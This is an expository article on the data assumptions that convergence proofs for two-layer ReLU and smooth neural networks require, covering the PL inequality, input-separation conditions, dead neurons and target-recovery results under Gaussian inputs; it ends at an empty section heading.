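# Data assumptions in convergence proofs for ReLU and smooth neural networks

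## What does a convergence proof for a neural network have to show?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the function reproduces the labels of a collection of examples. The standard method is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the total error changes with each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error. This works well in practice, but it is hard to explain why, because the error is not a convex function of the weights, so gradient descent can stop at a point where the error is not the lowest possible. A convergence proof shows where gradient descent ends up and how quickly it gets there. Nearly all such proofs require conditions on the training inputs, and these conditions depend on the network's activation function and, above all, on what is being proved.

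### The network, the loss and the algorithm

Most of the theory concerns a network with one hidden layer, which the literature calls a two-layer network. It takes an input vector x with d coordinates and returns

f(x; θ) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x).

Each of the m hidden neurons has a vector of input weights wᵣ and a single output weight aᵣ. The width is m, θ is all the trained weights, and σ is the activation, a fixed function of one variable. Papers differ slightly in how they scale the sum and which weights they train. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, put a factor 1/√m in front of the sum and, in their main theorem, train only the wᵣ. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, use 1/m and train both layers.

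Given n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the squared training loss is

L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)².

Gradient descent with step size η follows the rule θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ). Gradient flow is its limit as η goes to zero, the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Many proofs start with the flow because it has no step size, and then adapt the argument to finite steps.

The ReLU is σ(z) = max(0, z), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. Each neuron therefore has slope 0 (off) or 1 (on) for each training input, and the activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on for which inputs. When training changes an entry of the pattern, the gradient of the loss can jump. An activation is smooth if its derivative is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that |σ′(u) − σ′(v)| ≤ c|u − v| for some constant c and all u and v. For the functions in the table below, this means that the second derivative is bounded. There,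 s is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), t is tanh z, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable.

| Activation | σ(z) | σ′(z) | σ″(z) | Largest size of σ″ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 if z < 0, 1 if z > 0 | 0, undefined at z = 0 | no bound across the jump |
| tanh | t | 1 − t² | −2t(1 − t²) | 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.77 |
| sigmoid | s | s(1 − s) | s(1 − s)(1 − 2s) | 1/(6√3) ≈ 0.10 |
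| softplus | ln(1 + e^z) | s | s(1 − s) | 1/4 |
| GELU | zΦ(z) | Φ(z) + zφ(z) | (2 − z²)φ(z) | √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 |
| SiLU | zs | s + zs(1 − s) | s(1 − s)(2 + z(1 − 2s)) | 1/2 |

*Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) collects bounds of this kind. Its bound of 1/4 for SiLU is too small, as setting z = 0 in the last row confirms, but the theory requires only that the bound be finite.

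### From a Lipschitz gradient to descent

The first standard tool is the descent lemma. Suppose the gradient of the loss is itself Lipschitz, so that ‖∇L(θ′) − ∇L(θ)‖ ≤ β‖θ′ − θ‖ for all θ and θ′. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, give the short proof. Walk in a straight line from θ to θ′. After a fraction u of the way, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most βu‖θ′ − θ‖. Integrating over u from 0 to 1 gives

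L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (β/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

Now let θ′ be the result of one gradient step with η ≤ 1/β. The inequality becomes

L(θₖ₊₁) ≤ L(θₖ) − (η/2)‖∇L(θₖ)‖².

Every step lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the squared gradient. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, summing over K steps shows that the smallest squared gradient among them is at most 2L(θ₀)/(ηK). The gradient therefore gets small at some step, but the lemma alone does not determine how high the loss is there.

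Neural networks do not satisfy this hypothesis. With ReLU, the gradient jumps. With a smooth activation, the gradient is continuous, but no single β works for all weights if both layers are trained. For example, for one tanh neuron with input weight w, output weight a and a single training input x = 1, the second derivative of the loss with respect to w is a² at w = 0, which grows without limit as a grows. One common solution is to prove that the weights stay in a bounded region. This happens in very wide networks in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move and the network behaves like a linear model in fixed features. Another common solution, used by Mu and Klabjan, is to shrink the step size as the weights grow.

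### From descent to exponential decay

To say something about the loss itself one needs a second tool, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz or PL inequality. Write inf L for the lowest value the loss can approach. The inequality asks for a constant μ > 0 with

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ(L(θ) − inf L).

Wherever the loss is still high, the slope must be steep. Substituting this into the descent lemma takes one line and yields

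L(θₖ₊₁) − inf L ≤ (1 − ημ)(L(θₖ) − inf L),

so the excess loss shrinks by a constant factor at every step. Optimisation theorists call this linear convergence, although the decay is exponential in the number of steps. For gradient flow the argument is shorter still: the loss falls at rate ‖∇L‖², which is at least 2μ times the excess, and the excess therefore decays at least as fast as e^(−2μt).

Polyak and Łojasiewicz published the condition independently in 1963. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, named it after both and showed that it is weaker than the main conditions others had used to prove linear convergence. Nonconvex functions such as z² + 3 sin²z can satisfy it. For smooth functions, Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2022), in *Conditions for linear convergence of the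 gradient method for non-convex optimization*, proved that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient for linear convergence to the optimal value.

Putting ∇L = 0 in the inequality shows that every stationary point, meaning every setting of the weights with zero gradient, must be a global minimum. Network losses don't satisfy this requirement. In a tanh network with all weights at zero, every partial derivative vanishes, yet the loss is ½Σyᵢ². In their ten-year retrospective, *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) list the failure for neural networks among the criticisms of their condition, along with the complaint that μ may be so small that the exponential rate is useless for any reasonable number of iterations.

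Proofs for networks therefore establish the inequality only at the points that training actually visits. Let r be the vector of n residuals f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ, and J the matrix whose i-th row is the gradient of f(xᵢ; θ) with respect to the weights. By the chain rule ∇L = Jᵀr, and so

½‖∇L‖² = ½ r·(JJᵀ)r ≥ ½λ‖r‖² = λL,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the n by n matrix JJᵀ, known as the Gram matrix. As long as λ stays above some positive level during training, the PL inequality holds along the path and the loss decays to zero. This requires at least n trained weights, since otherwise JJᵀ cannot have full rank. It is also the place where the data come in: two identical inputs give J two identical rows, and λ is then zero.

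A proof can show convergence without a uniform bound on λ. Dana and colleagues follow the relative rate at which the loss falls under gradient flow, −(dL/dt)/L. The loss at time t equals its starting value times e^(−t·q), where q is the average of that rate up to time t. The loss therefore converges to zero if the long-run average is positive, even if the rate is low for a while.

### Four conclusions under one name

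Papers use the word "convergence" for at least four different results.

The weakest result is convergence to a stationary point. Proofs usually show that the smallest gradient norm in K steps tends to zero as K grows. Such a point may be a saddle or a minimum, and even at a local minimum the network may fit the data badly. There may also be no stationary point at finite weights. Mu and Klabjan report a training run in which the loss levelled off above that of the other networks while the weights kept growing. They interpret this as approaching a stationary point at infinity.

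Other theorems guarantee that training reaches the global minimum of a regularised loss, which is the training loss L plus a penalty on the weights such as (γ/2)‖θ‖² with γ > 0. With this penalty, the minimum cannot be a perfect fit. At the minimum, ∇L(θ) = −γθ. If the training error were zero, ∇L(θ) would also be zero, so θ would be zero and the network would output only zeros. The training loss at the regularised minimum does, however, approach inf L as γ tends to zero.

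Zero training error means that L tends to 0, so the network reproduces every label in the limit. Du and colleagues prove a result of this type, as do Dana and colleagues. Zero training error is slightly stronger than global convergence, which only requires L to tend to its lowest possible value, even if that value is above 0.

The most demanding conclusion is recovery of a target network. The labels come from a network of the same kind, yᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ*), and the proof must show that training finds that network, up to changes that don't change the function, such as reordering the neurons.

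With noiseless labels, recovering the target implies zero training error. Zero training error implies a global minimum of L, and a global minimum is a stationary point. None of these implications reverses in general. The all-zero tanh network is stationary without being a minimum, and a wide network can fit n labels in infinitely many ways, most of them unrelated to the target. Several earlier papers assume Gaussian inputs and labels from a target network, and Du and colleagues remark that reaching the global minimum in that setting amounts to recovering the target. This holds when the loss is an average over the whole input distribution, or when the sample is rich enough to determine the target, but not for a wide network and a small sample. A minimum of the regularised loss is a stationary point of that loss but, in general, not of L.

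### What proofs assume about the data

The assumptions on the inputs, roughly from mild to severe, are these.

- Bounded inputs: ‖xᵢ‖ ≤ B for every i.
- Distinct inputs: xᵢ ≠ xⱼ whenever i ≠ j.
- No two inputs parallel: no input is a multiple, positive or negative, of another.
- δ-separated inputs: every input has length 1, and both ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ ≥ δ and ‖xᵢ + xⱼ‖ ≥ δ whenever i ≠ j.
- Nearly orthogonal inputs: ‖XᵀX − D‖ < (min ‖xᵢ‖²/√n) · (min |yᵢ| / max |yᵢ|), where X has the inputs as its columns, D is the diagonal part of XᵀX, and the norm on the left is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.
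- Random inputs: the xᵢ are independent draws from a known distribution, usually Gaussian or uniform on a sphere.

Du and colleagues use the third condition. The fourth appears in *Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) and *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024). The fifth, due to Dana and colleagues, involves the labels as well as the inputs and is hardest to meet when some labels are much smaller than others.

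Boundedness hardly counts as an assumption, because any finite data set satisfies it; B matters only as a constant in the rates. Each of the next four conditions implies the one after it. Near-orthogonality of unit-length inputs implies |xᵢ·xⱼ| < 1/√n for every pair. Since ‖xᵢ ± xⱼ‖² = 2 ± 2xᵢ·xⱼ, such inputs are δ-separated with δ² = 2 − 2/√n, close to the largest possible value δ = √2. Separated inputs are never parallel, and inputs no two of which are parallel are distinct. For a finite set of unit vectors, "no two parallel" and "δ-separated for some δ > 0" are the same condition, which δ quantifies. Distinctness is strictly weaker, since x and 2x are distinct and parallel. Appending a constant coordinate 1 to every input, which gives each neuron a bias term, makes distinct inputs non-parallel, because (x, 1) and (x′, 1) are parallel only if x = x′.

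Random inputs satisfy the geometric conditions only with high probability, and how well they satisfy them depends on the dimension. For n points uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, Karhadkar and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − ε the points are δ-separated with δ at least a constant times (ε/n²)^(1/(d−1)). This follows because the chance that a given pair lies within δ, up to sign, is at most about (Cδ)^(d−1) for a constant C, and there are fewer than n² pairs. For 10,000 points and ε = 0.01, the bound on δ, ignoring the constant, is about 0.8 when d = 101 and 0.00001 when d = 3. Karhadkar and colleagues also prove that the closest pair really is about that close, so the small value in low dimension is not just the result of a loose bound.

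Near-orthogonality requires a much higher input dimension. Dana and colleagues show that suitably scaled random inputs satisfy their condition with high probability once d exceeds a constant times n², which means a dimension on the order of a million for a thousand samples.

A proof may also assume that the labels are realizable, meaning that a target network of the same kind as the trained one produced them. This guarantees that a perfect fit exists, provided the trained network is at least as wide as the target, and it does not restrict where the inputs lie.

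### Why zero error always needs a condition

Suppose two training inputs are identical but have the labels 0 and 1. The network returns the same number c for both, so together they contribute ½c² + ½(c − 1)² to the loss. This is at least 1/4 whatever the network's weights, width, activation or training method, as Oymak and Soltanolkotabi point out when they motivate their separation condition. Any theorem that guarantees zero training error for arbitrary labels must therefore assume at least that the inputs are distinct.

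Some networks cannot fit arbitrary labels even when the inputs are distinct. A ReLU network without bias terms satisfies f(2x) = 2f(x), so it cannot give x and 2x the same non-zero label. A tanh network without bias terms satisfies f(−x) = −f(x), so it cannot give x and −x the same non-zero label. Near-duplicate inputs are a milder problem. If two inputs lie δ apart and their labels differ by 1, a perfect fit exists, but the fitted function must have slope at least 1/δ somewhere between them. This is one reason the bounds depend on the size of δ and not only on whether it is positive.

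The weaker conclusions can still hold when labels conflict. For the two identical inputs with different labels, a network that outputs ½ is at a global minimum of the loss, with zero gradient and positive error. A penalised loss also has a minimum for this pair. This is why Mu and Klabjan can prove that the gradient tends to zero without any condition on the data set.

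## What goes wrong when a ReLU network meets arbitrary inputs?

Gradient descent can fail to train a ReLU network even when a perfect fit exists. The gradient of the loss jumps when a neuron switches on or off for some input, so the loss does not satisfy the hypothesis of the descent lemma. Also, a neuron that is off for every input has zero gradient, so gradient descent never changes its weights. Both problems occur even with one neuron and one input.

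### One neuron and one input

Suppose the network f(x; w) = σ(wx) has a single weight w and is trained on a single example with input x = 1 and label 1. The loss is L(w) = ½(σ(w) − 1)², and its gradient is (σ(w) − 1)σ′(w). For ReLU, the gradient is w − 1 when w > 0 and 0 when w < 0.

| w | ReLU gradient | Softplus gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | −0.000045 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.185 |
| −0.01 | 0 | −0.155 |
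| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.152 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.229 |

If ReLU training starts at w = −1, w stays there and the loss stays at ½, although w = 1 fits the label. Training with a step size below 1 takes w to 1 from any positive start. If the initial weight comes from a continuous distribution symmetric about zero, training therefore fails half the time.

With softplus, the gradient at w = −1 is (0.313 − 1) × 0.269 ≈ −0.185, so w increases. Gradient flow reaches the minimum at w = ln(e − 1) ≈ 0.54 from every starting point, but it can be slow. It takes about 5 units of time to get from −1 to 0, and about 22,000 to get from −10 to 0.

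The table also shows the jump. Between w = −0.01 and w = 0.01, the ReLU gradient changes by 0.99, while the softplus gradient changes by less than 0.004.

### The gradient jump

In a larger network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input weights wⱼ of one neuron is

∂L/∂wⱼ = aⱼ Σ rᵢxᵢ,

where rᵢ is the residual on the i-th example and the sum runs over the inputs for which the neuron is on. When the neuron switches on for xᵢ, the gradient jumps by aⱼrᵢxᵢ, however short the step that caused the switch. No constant β can bound the ratio of the jump to the length of the step. Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, proves this for one neuron with a bias term and any single example whose input and label are non-zero. Replacing ReLU with a close smooth approximation does not avoid the problem, because the Lipschitz constant grows without limit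 as the approximation improves. For example, ln(1 + e^(kz))/k approaches ReLU as k grows, and its largest second derivative is k/4.

The harm from the jump in the gradient depends on the jump's sign. In the one-neuron example, the loss bends downwards at w = 0, so it lies below the value extrapolated from the gradient. The inequality in the descent lemma therefore still holds there with β = 1, even though the gradient is not Lipschitz. The inequality fails when the loss bends upwards. Suppose the same neuron has two inputs, 1 and −1, both with the label −1. The loss is then ½(1 + |w|)² + ½, which has its minimum at w = 0 and a gradient of size at least 1 everywhere else. With a fixed step size η < 1, gradient descent from almost any start ends up alternating between values close to η/(2 − η) and −η/(2 − η). For η = 0.1 these are about ±0.053, and the loss stays about 0.054 above its minimum.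 A smaller step size brings w closer to the minimum, but the gradient never becomes small, whereas the descent lemma would guarantee that it does for a smooth loss.

The effect is visible in real training. For a smooth quadratic loss, gradient descent lowers the loss at every step if the largest second derivative is below 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) describes a ReLU network whose training loss began to oscillate before the largest second derivative reached that level. The researchers believe the kink in the ReLU was the cause.

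Shrinking the step size over time restores only a weak guarantee. In *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018) point out that earlier theory did not cover even the function (1 − max(0, w))², which is twice the loss in the one-neuron example. They assume that the weights stay bounded and that the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. They prove that every limit point of training is then stationary in a generalised sense, meaning that zero lies in the convex hull of the limits of nearby gradients. The theorem covers all popular ReLU architectures and requires no condition on the inputs, but it gives no convergence rate. It also does not rule out complete failure, since every w ≤ 0 in the one-neuron example is stationary in this sense.

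### Neurons that are off for every input

A neuron is dead if it is off for every training input. The sum in its gradient is then empty, so its input weights do not change. Its output weight does not change either, because the neuron outputs zero on every example. Changes in the other neurons cannot revive it. Neither can a penalty on the weights. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) shows that such a penalty only shrinks a dead neuron, without changing its direction.

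Neurons can also die during training if the steps are too large. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyses one ReLU neuron whose input and output weights are both trained, starting from equal positive values. When the only training example is input 1 with label 1, and the starting weights are not too large, the neuron never dies if the step size is at most √27/2 − 1 ≈ 1.60. Above that threshold, a step can make the input weight negative, which kills the neuron permanently. In simulations above the threshold, the neuron typically died, sometimes after a long delay.

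A few dead neurons do little damage in a wide network, but an input that switches off every neuron contributes nothing to the gradient. The network can then learn that input only if training on the other inputs happens to activate a neuron for it. *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) shows that such inputs are the only source of bad local minima for networks with one hidden layer, trained with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yf(x)) on two linearly separable classes with labels y = ±1. Networks with leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative z instead of slope 0, have no bad local minima in the same setting.

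Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, prove a much more general negative result. They consider fully connected networks of any depth and width with bias terms and normally distributed initial weights. They assume that the inputs are bounded and that the best prediction varies with the input. With positive probability, the expected loss then stays above the lowest value the network could reach, because all the neurons in a hidden layer may start out dead, which makes the network's output constant. The result covers stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, and popular variants such as Adam. The probability may be tiny. If each neuron in a layer of width m is dead with probability p, independently of the others, the whole layer is dead with probability pᵐ.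 But if the width stays bounded while the depth grows, the probability of failure tends to 1.

The theorem by Do and colleagues also covers max(0, z)². This activation is smooth, with the Lipschitz derivative 2max(0, z), but it's still flat for negative z. The flat half of the ReLU, not its kink, therefore causes dead neurons.

### Conditions that a single neuron needs

The simplest setting in which to ask about the inputs is a single neuron with d input weights and realizable labels. A target neuron with weights v of length 1 produces the labels, and training tries to minimise

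F(w) = E[½(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))²],

where the average E is over the distribution of inputs. A perfect fit exists, namely w = v. Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, show that gradient descent may still miss it unless both the inputs and the activation satisfy some condition.

Their bad input distribution for ReLU is essentially d separate copies of the one-neuron example. Its d equally likely inputs each lie along a different coordinate axis, at +1 or −1, whichever makes the neuron more likely to be off for that input at the start. The target neuron's weights have the same signs as the inputs and size 1/√d, so it is on for every input. Since each input involves only one weight, a weight that starts with the wrong sign never receives a gradient. With a probability that approaches 1 exponentially in d, at least a quarter of the weights start with the wrong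 sign, and the loss then never falls below 1/(8d). A neuron that outputs only zeros has loss 1/(2d). The result holds for gradient flow, gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, and for any initialisation that draws the weights independently.

These inputs are orthogonal unit vectors, so they satisfy all the geometric conditions from the previous section. Good separation therefore doesn't help a single neuron. It helps only when the network has enough neurons for every input to activate some of them. Dana and colleagues need about log n neurons for this.

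The problem is also specific to gradient methods. Yehudai and Shamir note that another algorithm, Isotron, learns a single neuron with hardly any assumptions, whereas training a whole network is NP-hard in the worst case.

To show that the activation matters too, Yehudai and Shamir consider periodic activations with Gaussian inputs. An example is σ(z) = sin(ωz)/ω, which is smooth and has slope at most 1. At w = 0 the gradient of F is −e^(−ω²/2)v, so gradient descent moves in the right direction. But for ω = 10 the gradient's length is about 10⁻²², so even slight numerical noise would drown it out. Drawing on earlier work by Shamir, they argue that in high dimension the gradient at any fixed w is almost the same for nearly all targets. Their argument requires the activation to go through many periods over the typical range of v·x. With ω = 1 the factor is e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.6, and the target's direction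 is clear from the gradient at the origin.

Both difficulties disappear if the activation's slope stays above some γ > 0. Yehudai and Shamir prove that gradient descent then converges to v exponentially fast from any starting point, provided the slope is also bounded above and the inputs are bounded and span all directions. This result covers leaky ReLU despite its kink, even on the axis-aligned inputs where gradient descent fails with ReLU. It does not cover softplus, tanh or the sigmoid, because their slopes approach zero.

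### The spread condition

For activations that are flat or nearly flat in places, Yehudai and Shamir assume that the inputs are spread out around the origin. For every w, the projection of x onto the plane that contains w and v must have a density of at least ρ at every point of a disc of radius α around the origin. The activation must never decrease, and its slope must be at least γ between 0 and 2α. ReLU, softplus, tanh and the sigmoid all meet these two conditions on the activation.

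The proof looks at whether a small gradient step brings w closer to v, which it does if the following quantity is positive:

∇F(w)·(w − v) = E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) σ′(w·x) (w·x − v·x)].

Because σ never decreases, the expression inside the average is at least zero for every input, so it is enough to find some inputs for which it is positive. The proof uses the inputs in the disc for which w·x and v·x are both positive. They form a slice with angle π − φ, where φ is the angle between w and v, and the density condition guarantees that enough inputs fall in it. The slice disappears only when w and v point in opposite directions, as in the one-neuron example at w = −1.

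If gradient flow starts within distance 1 of the target v, its squared distance to v shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt), with λ = α⁴ργ²/210, so training recovers the target. For ReLU and Gaussian inputs, the best choice of α gives λ ≈ 0.0016, far below the true rate of 1 near the target.

A small random initialisation falls within distance 1 of v with probability close to ½. For ReLU and inputs whose distribution is the same in every direction, Yehudai and Shamir raise the probability of success to nearly 1 by showing that the angle between w and v never grows. That argument does not extend to other distributions. When they ran gradient descent from three starting points with Gaussian inputs centred away from the origin, the angle grew at first, although every run eventually reached the target. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent*,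 instead show that a small random start almost always has a slightly lower loss than w = 0, and that training then stays away from the flat region. This gives a success probability close to 1 for bounded inputs that satisfy the spread condition and are not too concentrated in any direction.

No finite data set satisfies the spread condition, because a finite set of points has no density, so the theorem is about the expected loss and not the training loss. It also excludes GELU and SiLU, which decrease for some negative z, though *Learning a Single Neuron for Non-monotonic Activation Functions* (Wu, 2022) proves that gradient descent can learn such neurons from Gaussian inputs.

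Bias terms also violate this assumption, because they add a constant coordinate to every input, and that coordinate has no spread. Vardi and colleagues show that if the inputs are uniform on a small ball of radius ε and all the weights, including the bias, start uniformly between −1 and 1, then with probability at least ½ − ε√d the neuron starts dead and its weights never change. Even if the bias starts at zero, gradient flow fails to learn the target neuron about half the time when that neuron is active only on a thin cap of the ball. The final loss is tiny in that case, but it can be substantial if more of the inputs lie in the cap.

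### Averaging over inputs or over weights

Most convergence proofs for ReLU networks get around both obstacles by averaging over either random inputs or random initial weights.

With random inputs, the loss is an average over infinitely many inputs, and a small change in w switches the neuron on or off for only a small share of them, so the gradient changes gradually. If the distribution of inputs looks the same in every direction, turning w by an angle φ changes the neuron's state for a fraction φ/π of them. A step of length ε perpendicular to w turns it by about ε/‖w‖, so the gradient is Lipschitz away from w = 0 but not near it. The neuron also cannot be dead, because it is active on half the inputs for any non-zero w. For Gaussian inputs, the gradient has an explicit formula. This approach works for a single neuron and can prove recovery of a target, but it usually requires realizable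 labels, and a proof for a finite data set must also show that the sample is large enough.

With random weights, the inputs can be a fixed, finite set and the labels can be arbitrary, because the proof averages over the neurons. Du and colleagues draw each initial wⱼ from a standard Gaussian, so wⱼ·xᵢ starts as a standard normal variable for any input xᵢ of length 1. If training moves wⱼ by at most R, the neuron can switch sides on xᵢ (from on to off or the reverse) only if that product started between −R and R, which has probability at most 2R/√(2π) ≈ 0.8R. With 1,000 neurons and R = 0.01, at most 8 neurons on average can switch sides on a given input. Each of the m neurons contributes at most 1/m to each entry of the Gram matrix, so a few switches barely change it. About half the neurons are on for each input at the start, so every input has a gradient.

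This argument leads to zero training error but not to recovery of a target. It needs a network wide enough that no neuron has to move far, and inputs for which the smallest eigenvalue is positive at the start. Random initial weights are also easier to justify than random inputs, since whoever trains the network chooses the initial weights but usually not the distribution of the inputs.

Small networks on a fixed data set have too few neurons to average over, so proofs have to track the activation pattern directly. They must rule out, for example, that the neurons align early in training and leave some inputs with no active neuron. High-dimensional random inputs make this easier because they are nearly orthogonal, so fitting one input hardly affects a neuron's response to the others. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*,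 show that in this setting the activation pattern of a model with one or two neurons soon stops changing, with high probability.

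## What does assuming random inputs buy?

For Gaussian inputs, the gradient of the expected loss has an explicit formula. Researchers have used it to prove recovery of a target network, the most demanding of the four conclusions. The proofs cover very small networks, or larger ones initialized close to the target. Even with Gaussian inputs and realizable labels, gradient descent can get stuck once the target has six neurons.

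### The expected gradient for one neuron

Let the coordinates of x be independent standard normal variables, and let a ReLU neuron with weights w learn a target neuron with weights v. The expected loss is again F(w) = E[½(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))²]. Only inputs that switch the neuron on contribute to the gradient, so

∇F(w) = E[(w·x)x · 1{w·x > 0}] − E[(v·x)x · 1{w·x > 0 and v·x > 0}],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

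The first term is w/2, because the average of (w·x)x over all inputs is w, and by symmetry half of it comes from the inputs with w·x > 0. For the second term, only the part of x in the plane of v and w matters. Suppose v = (1, 0) in that plane, and let w make an angle θ with v. Write x = r(cos φ, sin φ). The direction φ is uniform, r² averages 2, and both neurons are on when φ lies between θ − π/2 and π/2, a wedge of angle π − θ. The second term is therefore

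(1/π) ∫ cos φ · (cos φ, sin φ) dφ = [(π − θ)v + sin θ · w/‖w‖]/(2π),

with the integral taken over the wedge. For a target of any length, the result is

∇F(w) = w/2 − [(π − θ)v + ‖v‖ sin θ · w/‖w‖]/(2π).

Tian (2017), in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, and Brutzkus and Globerson (2017), in *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, both use this formula. It is continuous except at w = 0. The gradient approaches −v/2 as w shrinks to zero along the direction of v, but approaches 0 along the opposite direction. Averaging over Gaussian inputs therefore removes all the gradient jumps of a finite data set except the one at the origin.

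Take v = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), so that θ = π/2. The gradient is (0, 0.5) − (0.25, 0.159) ≈ (−0.25, 0.34). A descent step of size 1 moves w to about (0.25, 0.66), which reduces its angle to v from 90° to about 69°. The same happens from other starting points, because a step of size η gives

w − η∇F(w) = (1 − η/2 + η‖v‖ sin θ/(2π‖w‖)) w + (η(π − θ)/(2π)) v.

If η < 2 and θ is strictly between 0 and π, both coefficients are positive, so the new weight vector lies between w and v. The only bad starting points are w = 0 and those exactly opposite v, where the coefficient of v is zero and w shrinks towards the origin. Near the target, the gradient is about (w − v)/2, and w approaches v exponentially fast.

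### From one neuron to a filter

Tian's convergence proof for one neuron uses the distance ‖w − v‖ between the weights w and the target v instead of the angle between them. Under gradient flow, this distance decreases whenever it starts below ‖v‖. The good starting points therefore fill a ball around v with the origin on its surface. Near the origin, this ball is almost a half-space, so a tiny random start lands in it almost half the time. With 100 input coordinates, a start drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 0.025‖v‖ around the origin lands in the good region with probability at least 45%, compared with at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if the radius is 2‖v‖.

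By following the angle, as Yehudai and Shamir later did for one neuron, Brutzkus and Globerson obtain a success probability close to 1, and they do so for a simple convolutional network. Such a network applies the same weight vector w, called a filter, to several patches of the input. With p patches x[1], …, x[p] that do not overlap, the output is

f(x; w) = (1/p)(σ(w·x[1]) + … + σ(w·x[p])).

If a target filter v produces the labels and p > 1, the expected loss has a local maximum at w = 0, its minimum at w = v, and a saddle at a negative multiple of v. This saddle has no direction of negative curvature, so general theorems about escaping saddles do not apply. But the angle between w and v decreases at every step, so gradient descent cannot converge to the saddle, which lies at 180° to v, unless it starts at that angle. From a random point on the unit sphere, gradient descent reduces the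 loss to order ε in about 1/ε² steps.

Without an assumption on the inputs, training this network is NP-complete. Brutzkus and Globerson trained it on two sets of 800 examples labelled by the same target filter, so only the inputs differed. They built the inputs of one set from a hard combinatorial problem and drew those of the other from a Gaussian. AdaGrad, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, recovered the target from the Gaussian set. On the combinatorial set it got stuck at a loss of 0.06, not far below the loss of about 0.1 that all-zero weights give.

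Even with Gaussian inputs, gradient descent can miss the target if the patches overlap. For a filter with two weights that moves along the input one coordinate at a time, Brutzkus and Globerson give a target that gradient descent misses with probability at least ¼. In experiments with more than 1,200 targets and various filter sizes and overlaps, they estimated that a random start reached the target with probability at least 1/17, so restarting helps in practice.

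### Several neurons and a finite sample

With several target neurons, each trained neuron has to find a different one. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by first computing a starting point close to the target. This is possible because certain averages over Gaussian inputs reveal the target weights. Suppose the label is y = σ(v₁·x) + … + σ(vₖ·x), where σ is the ReLU and each vⱼ has length 1. Integration by parts gives

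E[yx] = ½ Σ vⱼ and E[y(xxᵀ − I)] = (1/√(2π)) Σ vⱼvⱼᵀ.

The first average gives the sum of the target vectors, and the second gives the subspace they span. Similar averages with products of more coordinates of x form a tensor, an array with more than two indices. Decomposing this tensor can identify the individual vⱼ, and gradient descent then starts from these estimates.

Zhong and colleagues prove that this combination recovers the target if the activation is smooth and homogeneous, meaning that multiplying z by a positive number c multiplies σ(z) by a fixed power of c. The function max(0, z)² qualifies, but tanh, the sigmoid, softplus, GELU and SiLU do not. The proof also uses fresh samples at every step, so that the current weights are independent of the data in the next gradient.

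*Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to ReLU and uses the same sample at every step. It shows that the gradient on the sample is close to the expected gradient at all weights near the target simultaneously, so the proof works even though the weights depend on the sample. If the number of neurons and other properties of the target are fixed, gradient descent approaches the target exponentially fast until the squared error in the weights is on the order of d log(n)/n. This bound is not zero even when the labels contain no noise. The proof also requires linearly independent target vectors and a sample size that grows as k⁹, where k is the number of neurons.

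All four results assume Gaussian inputs and labels from a target network.

| Result | Target | Loss | Start | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian | One ReLU neuron | Expected loss | Random, close to zero | Recovery with probability close to ½ |
| Brutzkus and Globerson | One ReLU filter on separate patches | Expected loss | Random, on the unit sphere | Recovery with probability close to 1 |
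| Zhong and colleagues | Fewer than d neurons, smooth homogeneous activation | Finite sample, fresh at each step | Tensor method | Recovery with high probability |
| Zhang and colleagues | ReLU neurons with linearly independent weights, noisy labels | Finite sample, reused | Tensor method | Recovery up to a statistical error |

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

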